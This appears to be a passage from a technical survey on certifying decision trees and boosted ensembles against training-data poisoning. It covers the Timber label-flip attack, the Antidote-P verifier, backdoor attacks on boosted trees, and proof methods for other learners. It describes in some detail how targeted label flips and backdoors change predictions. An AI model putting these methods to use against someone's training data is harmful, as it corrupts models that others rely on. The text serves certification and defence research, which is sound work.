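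*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* computes both limits for label flips. In one example, changing the labels of two out of thousands of training images is enough to make a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. Nobody seems to have published both limits for individual inputs to trees. The best-developed attack on trees aims to lower overall accuracy rather than target individual inputs.

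### What Timber marks

In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori present Timber as the first poisoning attack to exploit how the learner chooses a tree's splits. The attacker knows the training data and the learner's settings, and may flip up to k labels. Timber tries flipping each record's label, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most, and repeats this k times. With 5,000 records and 500 flips, this could require training 2.5 million trees.

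To save time, Timber marks a record as *stable* at a node if flipping its label would leave the node's split unchanged. When it tries a flip, it follows the record down the tree and retrains only the part below the first node where the record is not stable.

Marking a record as stable at a split proves that flipping its label alone cannot change that split. The check is exact. Flipping labels doesn't change the features, so the list of possible splits stays the same. A split's score depends only on how many records of each label are on each side, so there are four kinds of flip, one for each label on each side. All flips of one kind give the same new score. Timber computes these scores for every possible split and compares the current split with each of the others. If flipping a record's label would put another split ahead, the record is not stable.

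Timber uses entropy, but the check works equally well with Gini impurity. On the 13 points, the best split is x ≤ 10, with a score of 3.11. Flipping a white record on the left of the split raises the score to 4.00, and flipping a black one there lowers it to 1.78. The right side has only black records, and flipping one raises the score to 4.61. Ten of the 13 records are stable, and the table shows the other three.

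| Record flipped | New score of x ≤ 10 | New best split | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, white to black | 4.00 | x ≤ 9 | 3.00 |
| 11, black to white | 4.61 | x ≤ 11 | 3.20 |
| 12, black to white | 4.61 | x ≤ 12 | 4.36 |

This is enough to show that the depth-1 tree's prediction for an input of 5 is robust to one flip. If the flipped record is stable, the input's group still has at least six white records and at most three black ones. The other three flips move the threshold to 9, 11 or 12, and the input still falls in a group with a large white majority.

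Antidote-P cannot prove this. Its score interval for x ≤ 4 starts at 3.05, lower than the actual score of every split, so it has to keep x ≤ 4 as a possible best split. That split sends the input to four white and four black records, so the proof fails.

The same procedure would give a sound and complete verifier for one flip on any dataset, with at most one partial retraining per training record. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori use the marks only to speed up their attack.

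### Why the marks do not add up

The records at 13 and 14 are both stable, but flipping both changes the split. The score of x ≤ 10 rises to 5.11, so the tree splits on x ≤ 0 instead, which scores 4.50. An input of 18 then falls among nine white and three black records, so its prediction changes from black to white. No single flip changes this prediction, so r is exactly 2.

A verifier for larger budgets therefore has to consider sets of records, which are usually too numerous to list. At a single node, it can count flips by group instead. Two splits divide the records into at most eight groups, by label and by side of each split, and only the number of flips in each group matters. Up to ten flips can fall into eight groups in 43,758 ways, so a computer could check exactly whether ten flips can make one particular alternative split score better than the current one.

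Counting by group gets harder further down the tree, because the same flips also affect the next node, where other splits divide the records differently. To track the flips' effect, the verifier must divide the eight groups again for every split it considers. With many features, the groups soon hold only a few records each, and counting by group saves little work.

Timber avoids this by flipping one record at a time, then retraining and marking the new tree after each flip. It finds k flips that do damage, but another set of k flips might do more.

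### What Timber does to forests

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori tested Timber on random forests and report no losses for single trees. Their forests have 7 to 15 trees, each trained on the full training set instead of a random sample. The attacker flips between 1% and 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class.

They also tested two defences. One relabels a record if enough of its nearest neighbours share another label. The other is the hash-based voting ensemble of Chen and colleagues, here with 5 to 40 forests. The table shows the results at the largest budget.

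| Dataset | Records | Clean accuracy | After Timber | With relabelling | With voting | Clean F1 | F1 after Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 96% | 88% | 90% | 89% | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 99% | 86% | 92% | 91% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 94% | 81% | 85% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 96% | 71% | 92% | 96% | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The eight-point loss of accuracy on Musk2 understates the damage, because only 15% of the records are positive and a program that always predicts "negative" would be 85% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of positives that the model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than half. The budget of 10% of all records is also larger than it sounds, because it equals about two thirds of the number of positive records.

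Each defence recovers about 0.15 of F1 on average and leaves a loss of about 0.16. Both work well on the breast cancer data, where a single test already separates the classes almost perfectly. On Musk2, neither defence recovers more than two points of accuracy. The tuning favoured the defender. The attacker also aimed the poison at the undefended forest, so one who knew about the defence might do more damage.

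These results are consistent with the certificates for voting ensembles. If one flip can ruin one forest, a vote among 40 forests can withstand at most 20 flips. The attacker on Spambase makes about 368 flips, well above that limit.

Timber's shortcut does not carry over to boosted trees, because one flipped label can change every later tree and leave little of the old ensemble to reuse.

### Searching at random for a counterexample

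The random search by Meyer and colleagues comes closer to testing individual predictions. They retrained a COMPAS tree on 10,000 altered training sets at each of four budgets, and the table gives the results. An input counts as refuted if any retrained tree changed its predicted label.

| Labels flipped | Number (about) | Inputs refuted, of 100 | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23 | 4 | 86.7% |
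| 1% | 46 | 15 | 82.0% |
| 2% | 93 | 27 | 70% to 73% |
| 3% | 139 | 32 | 68.0% |

The undecided share is what remains after subtracting the refuted inputs and the predictions that Antidote-P proved robust. The proved share falls from 9.3% at the smallest budget to zero at the largest. The undecided share is approximate because the proof rates come from the whole test set.

Most of the progress at larger budgets comes from the attack, which is weak. There are about 10⁶² ways to choose 23 of the 4,629 labels, so 10,000 attempts cover almost none of them. Random flips also largely cancel each other out. The COMPAS leaf in the earlier example has 2,000 records and a majority lead of 640. If 46 flips fall at random across the training set, about 20 land in the leaf, 13 on majority records and seven on minority ones. The lead then shrinks by about 13, compared with 92 if an attacker aims all 46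 at the leaf's majority records.

Meyer and colleagues recommend developing a smarter search for small changes that break robustness. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori likewise left random flips out of their comparison because the flips performed so poorly at budgets up to 10%.

### Random flips in forests and boosted trees

Most other experiments on label flipping use far larger budgets and report overall measures such as accuracy, not results for each input. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared ten kinds of model on 8,054 malware samples from seven families. They flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family at random.

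Random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and an older form of gradient boosting all reached about 98% accuracy or more on clean data. The random forest was the least robust; its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. XGBoost and LightGBM did only slightly better. The older gradient boosting was robust, as was a support vector machine, whose accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong.

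A model can survive so many wrong labels because there are seven families. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other six, the correct label still has 40% and each wrong one has 10%. (The paper's introduction describes flipping test labels, but that would have lowered the support vector machine's measured accuracy from the start. The experimental section describes flipping training labels, which fits the results.)

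In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% to 20% of the labels in two image datasets lowered the accuracy of random forests by at most 0.75 percentage points, while linear models lost much more. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy on network traffic fell by up to 40% in severe cases, and that forests and gradient boosting were more stable than logistic regression and a neural network.

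The two boosting results on the malware data also differ sharply, although the algorithms are closely related. Settings such as tree depth and learning rate may matter as much as the choice between forests and boosting. A deep tree can give a single mislabelled record its own leaf, while a shallow tree has to average it with other records. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

### Backdoors and inserted files

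Recent attacks on boosted trees mostly plant backdoors. *CatBack* (2025) reports success rates of about 94% to 100% against XGBoost on several tabular datasets, with little visible effect on ordinary accuracy. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), adding backdoor records to a trained model gave a success rate of 100%, and removing their influence returned the rate to the clean model's level.

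Backdoor attacks don't provide an upper limit on r for an unmodified input, because the attacker also adds a trigger to the input. Among the certificates for boosted trees, only feature partitioning covers these attacks, as long as the trigger affects few enough columns.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) is closer to the threat that Antidote covers. It inserts disguised files into the training data of a boosted malware detector, up to 10% of the total, and the damage varies greatly with the program that generates the files. But the attack aims to cause errors in general, so the paper does not show how few files would change the classification of one particular program.

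### Why lost accuracy does not measure the slack

An attack on accuracy gives upper limits on r for some inputs. On Spambase, Timber's 368 flips lower accuracy by 13 points, so they change at least 13% of the test predictions, and r is at most 368 for each of those inputs. But Timber selects flips for their combined effect, so a much smaller number, such as five, might have been enough to change any one of those predictions. The attack gives no limit for inputs whose predictions did not change.

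Many predictions can also be fragile when accuracy barely falls, as in the earlier example of a tree with 125 leaves. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a case from vehicle recognition in which flipping 48 training labels, or 0.5%, made the model label about 96% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by at most about three points. This limit holds for any kind of model, including trees.

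The published proofs and attacks also concern different models. Antidote-P verifies single trees, usually with one or two levels, whereas Timber attacks forests with trees up to 20 levels deep. Work on both Antidote and Timber uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, but Antidote's proofs cover removed records and Timber flips labels, so subtracting one set of results from the other would be meaningless.

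### An experiment that would measure it

A direct test would run Antidote-P and an attack on the same tree learner and training set, under the same label-flip threat. For each test input, Antidote-P would find the largest budget n at which it can prove that the prediction stays the same, and an attack on that input alone would look for the smallest budget m that changes the prediction. The test would report the share of inputs proved, refuted and undecided at each budget, and the gap between n and m for each input.

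The attack could reverse the majority in the input's leaf. If the leading label is ahead by d records, flipping ⌊d/2⌋ + 1 of that label's records is enough, provided the splits stay the same. The attack could also flip labels so that the tree chooses a rival split, one that sends the input to a group with a different majority. It could use the eight groups described earlier to find the flips that help that rival most. After either attempt, retraining the tree would confirm whether the prediction changed, since a third split might have won instead.

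*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) comes close to a poisoning attack on boosted trees. It takes 100 test inputs from each of 22 datasets, ranks the training records by their estimated influence on each input, changes 0.1% to 2% of the labels in that order, and retrains. It reports how much the error on the input grows, but not how many labels must be changed to change the prediction.

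In its experiments, retraining without each record in turn correctly identified the most influential one. But removing the top two records in that ranking had, on average, less effect than removing only the first, because the first removal changes the trees and makes the rest of the ranking out of date. Recomputing the ranking after every removal worked better. The most effective method for label edits kept the structure of the trees fixed and recomputed only the leaf values.

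Work on other models suggests that a targeted search could settle many cases. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) reports that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points could always change a prediction of the simple two-class models it studied. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and combines a quick proof with a search through the training sets that could still break robustness. On the CIFAR10 images, with up to 150 removals allowed, this combined method decided every test case, while an earlier method that could only prove robustness decided 36%.

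With trees, an input could be undecided because the proof is loose or because the attack is weak, so the experiment also needs cases where the exact answer is known. Small budgets make this possible. Drug Consumption has 1,262 training records, so there are about 796,000 ways to flip exactly two labels. It is feasible to train a depth-1 tree on each resulting dataset. Together with the 1,262 single flips, this would show exactly which predictions are robust to a budget of two. The number of robust predictions that Antidote-P fails to prove would then directly measure how loose its proofs are.

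## Why boosting resists a direct proof, and what is proved for other learners

Partition voting protects the combined vote of many XGBoost models, but not any single model. A direct proof would cover one boosted ensemble trained on all the data by an unchanged learner, as Antidote does for a single tree. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a proof. The review of earlier work in *Abstract Gradient Training* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) lists certificates for linear models, private learners and voting ensembles, but none for boosting.

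Boosting is hard to certify against poisoning because each tree depends on the training data and on every tree before it. Analyzing a finished model is easier because its trees are fixed. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) computed tight bounds on how far an attacker must alter an *input* to change the prediction of a boosted ensemble, even one with hundreds of deep trees.

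### How one label reaches every record

When boosting uses squared loss to predict a number, each record's target in a round is its residual, the label minus the current prediction. The learner fits a tree to these targets, sets each leaf's value to the average target of its records, multiplies it by a learning rate and adds the result to those records' predictions.

Suppose a leaf holds ten records, the learning rate is 0.1, and an attacker raises one label by 1. The leaf value rises by 0.1, so the prediction for each of the ten records rises by 0.01. This changes all ten targets in the next round. The altered record's target rises by 0.99, and the other nine fall by 0.01.

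The next tree groups the records differently, and one of the nine may land in a leaf with nine records from elsewhere. Its target is 0.01 too low, which lowers that leaf's value by 0.001 and raises the targets of the other records there by 0.0001, even though they never shared a leaf with the altered record. After a few more rounds, the change may have reached the whole training set.

With squared loss, boosting trains each new tree on every record, however small its residual. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) instead describes each new tree as trained on the records that earlier trees misclassified, which would confine the effect to fewer records.

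Antidote's pair ⟨T, n⟩ cannot describe the result, because it requires all but n of the records to be exactly as they are in T, and from the second round on, every target may differ slightly. A verifier could store an interval for each target instead, but the intervals grow. In a leaf of ten, a record's new target is 0.99 times its old one minus 0.01 times each of the other nine. If all ten old targets have intervals of the same width, the tightest interval for the new one is 0.99 + 9 · 0.01 = 1.08 times as wide. After 100 such rounds, the intervals are about 2,200 times as wide as at the start.

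The true effect does not grow like this. As long as the splits stay the same, each round subtracts a tenth of the leaf's average change from the change in each record's target. This cannot increase the sum of the squared changes, so raising one label by 1 never moves any target by more than 1, no matter how many rounds follow.

### Small shifts and different splits

But the splits can change. A regression tree scores a split by how much it reduces the squared error, which depends on the sum of the targets on each side. Shifting a few targets by 0.0001 can be enough to reverse the order of two splits with nearly equal scores. The records then fall into different leaves, and the next round's targets can change sharply.

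A single tree has the same instability, and Antidote handles it by keeping every test the learner might choose. In boosting, the alternatives multiply from round to round. If two tests remain possible in each of 100 rounds of depth-1 trees, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible ensembles. A verifier cannot follow them separately, and merging them produces wide intervals again.

Antidote also benefits from needing only counts, which n missing records can change by at most n. Boosting instead uses sums of real-valued targets, and the uncertainty in those sums depends on all earlier rounds.

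### What other unchanged learners allow

Proofs exist for other unchanged learners, mostly linear models and neural networks. They include *Abstract Gradient Training*, Meyer and colleagues' work on dataset multiplicity (2023), the 2025 study of targeted poisoning of linear classifiers, and Sosnin and colleagues' exact verifier (2026). *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) covers very wide networks. The table gives one main result for each.

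| Work | Learner | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Linear regression used as a classifier | Closed-form solution, exact | With 1% of labels possibly wrong, 84.4% of predictions on images of ones and sevens cannot change |
| *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* | Any linear classifier | Solver on parts of the data, plus retraining | Census Income, 80,136 records: average limits of 87 and 2,542 label changes |
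| *Abstract Gradient Training* | Networks trained by gradient descent | Intervals carried through training | Retinal scans: about 600 wrong labels in a batch of 6,000 before the guarantee falls to the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Linear models trained by gradient descent | One integer program for the whole of training | 100 records: exact worst case for up to five label flips |
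| Sabanayagam and colleagues | Graph networks of infinite width | Integer program, exact | With 5% of labels possibly wrong, 86.4% of predictions stay fixed |

The percentages cannot be compared, because the data, threats and kinds of guarantee differ. The methods are more informative, because each relies on a property of its learner that boosted trees only partly share.

### Predictions that are weighted sums of labels

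Linear regression has a formula for its solution. If the matrix X holds the features of the training records and the vector y holds their labels, the prediction for an input x is

ŷ = z · y, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The weights z depend only on the features, which label errors do not change. With labels of −1 and 1, flipping label i moves the prediction by 2|zᵢ| in a known direction. The effects of several flips add up, so the worst n flips are the n with the largest effects in the harmful direction.

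For example, suppose a prediction is 0.6 and the three most harmful flips would lower it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Two flips leave it at 0.1 and three take it to −0.05, so the predicted class withstands exactly two flips. Meyer and colleagues check 10,000 predictions this way in about six minutes. With 1% of labels possibly wrong, they proved 61.3% of predictions robust on mortgage applications and 50.7% on a dataset for predicting income. Because the method is exact, every prediction not proved robust is fragile at that budget.

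They also tried a faster version that finds the range of each model weight separately and treats the ranges as independent. In one comparison where 2% of labels might be wrong, the exact method proved about 80% of predictions robust and the faster one proved none. Both used the same learner and data, so the difference came entirely from ignoring how the weights depend on one another.

Meyer and colleagues describe exact analysis of decision trees as "currently impractical", but their method would apply to a boosted ensemble with squared loss if its splits were chosen without the labels. Every leaf value is an average of targets, and every target is a label minus earlier leaf values, so the final prediction is again a weighted sum of the labels. A program could compute the weights in one pass through the rounds and then find the worst n flips by sorting. Nobody seems to have tried this, and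 choosing splits without labels would probably make the ensemble less accurate. An ordinary boosted learner uses the labels to choose its splits, so a flip that changes a split also changes the weights.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* assumes much less about the learner but reaches a weaker conclusion. It looks for the fewest label changes after which *some* linear classifier fits every training label and gives the input the class the attacker wants. It gets a lower bound by dividing the data into parts, using a solver to find the minimum for each part, and adding these minimums. Each part may use a different classifier, so the sum can be far below the true minimum. On Census Income, the bound is zero for more than half of the inputs.

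To find an upper limit, the method adds many copies of the input, all with the attacker's label, to the training data and trains a classifier. If this classifier gives the input that label, the limit is the number of original records it misclassifies.

The lower limit does not certify a particular trained model, because real linear classifiers rarely fit every label. If a model already misclassifies thousands of records, those records count towards the minimum even though the attacker does not need to flip their labels. So a few flips might change the model's prediction even where the lower limit is 500.

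### Carrying bounds through training

Neural networks have no such formula, so *Abstract Gradient Training* keeps an interval for each parameter and updates it after every step of gradient descent. Earlier poisoning makes the parameters uncertain, so each record's gradient becomes an interval. The attacker may also have altered up to n records in the current batch, so the method adds the n largest effects those changes could have.

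A proof for boosting would need the same bookkeeping, with every target slightly uncertain and at most n labels directly altered, but the learner responds differently to these changes. Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps, each in the direction of an average over the batch. In a batch of 6,000, one altered record contributes a 6,000th of the update. A slightly different average leads to slightly different parameters, whereas it may cause a tree learner to choose another split.

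Even for gradient descent, the proof needs a limit on each record's influence. If the attacker can replace records with arbitrary ones, a single record's gradient could be of any size, so the method requires the learner to clip large gradients, and the guarantee applies to this altered learner. Ordinary training is enough for label flips and bounded changes.

The bounds are often loose because they assume the worst case for every parameter at once, which no single attack could achieve. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition voting gave stronger guarantees than the interval method at every budget, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the interval method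 took a few seconds.

An experiment in *Abstract Gradient Training* shows where the analysis loses precision. A model with ten parameters trains for 14 steps on 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, and the attacker may flip one label. The table gives the total width of the final parameter intervals.

| Analysis of each step | Passed between steps | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
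| Exact solver | Intervals | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact solver, all 14 steps as one problem | Everything | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Analysing each step exactly removes less than half of the bounds' width. Letting the solver also use the links between steps, such as the fact that the same label is wrong throughout, removes nearly all the rest. Boosting often runs for hundreds of rounds, so even a perfect method for analysing one tree would probably give very wide bounds if it passed only intervals from each round to the next.

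### Exact verification on small problems

Sosnin and colleagues build on the version that solves everything at once. Their integer program has a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker altered each record, and these variables can sum to at most n. It also has a copy of the model's parameters for every training step, with equations linking each copy to the next. The solver looks for the alterations that do the most damage.

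The formulation covers neural networks with hidden layers, but all the published experiments use a single linear layer. On 100 half-moon points, the solver proved the worst case for up to five label flips within its one-hour limit. This is only slightly better than brute force, since retraining on every possible set of flips is feasible for up to about four flips. With six or more, the solver ran out of time but still gave a valid bound. Earlier interval methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy on all the small datasets in these experiments.

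Sabanayagam and colleagues analyze neural networks without following the training steps. An infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose solution must satisfy a known list of conditions. They write those conditions directly into an integer program, with three yes-or-no variables for each label. For a network of finite width, the guarantee holds only if the network is wide enough, and then only with high probability.

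Their main result is for a dataset of papers linked by citations, only 20 of which have labels for training, so a budget of 5% is one wrong label. The certificate is collective, so the attacker must use the same flip against all 50 test papers. With two wrong labels the proven share falls from 86.4% to 55.6%, and with three to 46.8%. The paper calls enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips, but there are only 1,350 ways to flip up to three of 20 labels, so enumeration would have worked here too. The integer program becomes useful with more labels, although its running time can grow exponentially with their number.

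### An exact solver for one shallow tree

Exact solvers can generally verify a trained tree against altered inputs, despite the computation required. Gerlach and colleagues contrast trees with state-of-the-art neural networks in this respect. Researchers have also used solvers to train trees. *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths* (Janota and Morgado, 2020) expresses the search for an optimal tree as a logic problem. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) does the same for trees that withstand altered inputs, and also expresses the search as an integer program.

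These programs start from a known dataset and search for a tree. A poisoning verifier would do the reverse, with a known rule for building the tree and an unknown dataset. For label flips and a depth of 1, it would have to encode four things:

- **The attack.** Each record needs a yes-or-no variable for whether its label is flipped, and the sum may not exceed n. Records with the same features and label are interchangeable, so one whole-number variable can cover all of them.
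- **The scores.** The number of white records on each side of a split is a sum of these variables. Flips do not change the size of a side, so each score is a quadratic expression.
- **The choice of split.** The chosen test must score no higher than any other. Allowing equal scores covers every way of breaking a tie.
- **The changed prediction.** In the group that the input reaches, another label must have at least as many records as the original one.

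If the solver proves that no solution exists, the prediction is robust. If it finds one, that solution is a poisoned training set that could change the prediction. Given enough time, the verifier would therefore be both sound and complete.

The 13 points show what this would gain over intervals. Let p be the number of white records among the five from 0 to 4, q the number among the four from 7 to 10, and r the number among the four from 11 to 14. Then

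score(x ≤ 10) = 2(p + q)(9 − p − q)/9 + 2r(4 − r)/4

score(x ≤ 4) = 2p(5 − p)/5 + 2(q + r)(8 − q − r)/8.

At the start p = 3, q = 4 and r = 0, which gives scores of 3.11 for x ≤ 10 and 6.40 for x ≤ 4. The same three numbers appear in both formulas, so the solver evaluates both scores under the same attack. After any single flip, x ≤ 4 still scores at least 1.54 more than x ≤ 10, and after any two flips at least 0.29 more. Three flips can reverse the order: making three of the last four records white gives 4.61 for x ≤ 10 and 4.15 for x ≤ 4. Antidote-P, by contrast, had to keep x ≤ 4 as a possible winner after just one flip.

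Modeling other threats takes more variables. If records can be missing from the training set, the verifier must add as many as n new records and let the solver choose their features. If some records may be fake, the group sizes change too, so the scores contain divisions by unknown numbers. These are integers in a small range, so a table of precomputed values could replace the divisions.

A second level makes the program much larger, because its scores depend on which test won at the first. Drug Consumption has 219 distinct feature values, so there are fewer than 50,000 pairs of first and second tests. Adult Income has 22,100 values, which gives nearly 500 million pairs. Antidote-P could first discard the tests that cannot win, leaving fewer for the solver to consider. Sosnin and colleagues similarly use interval bounds to narrow each variable's range before the solver starts.

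Extending the program to boosting would require a copy of every target for every round. With 1,000 records and 100 rounds, that is 100,000 real-valued variables, in addition to the choice of splits in each round. The largest label-flip problem that Sosnin and colleagues solved exactly had 100 records and a linear model. A realistic first attempt at boosting would therefore use two or three rounds of depth-1 trees on about 100 records. It would at least show how much of the spread from one label remains in an exact analysis.
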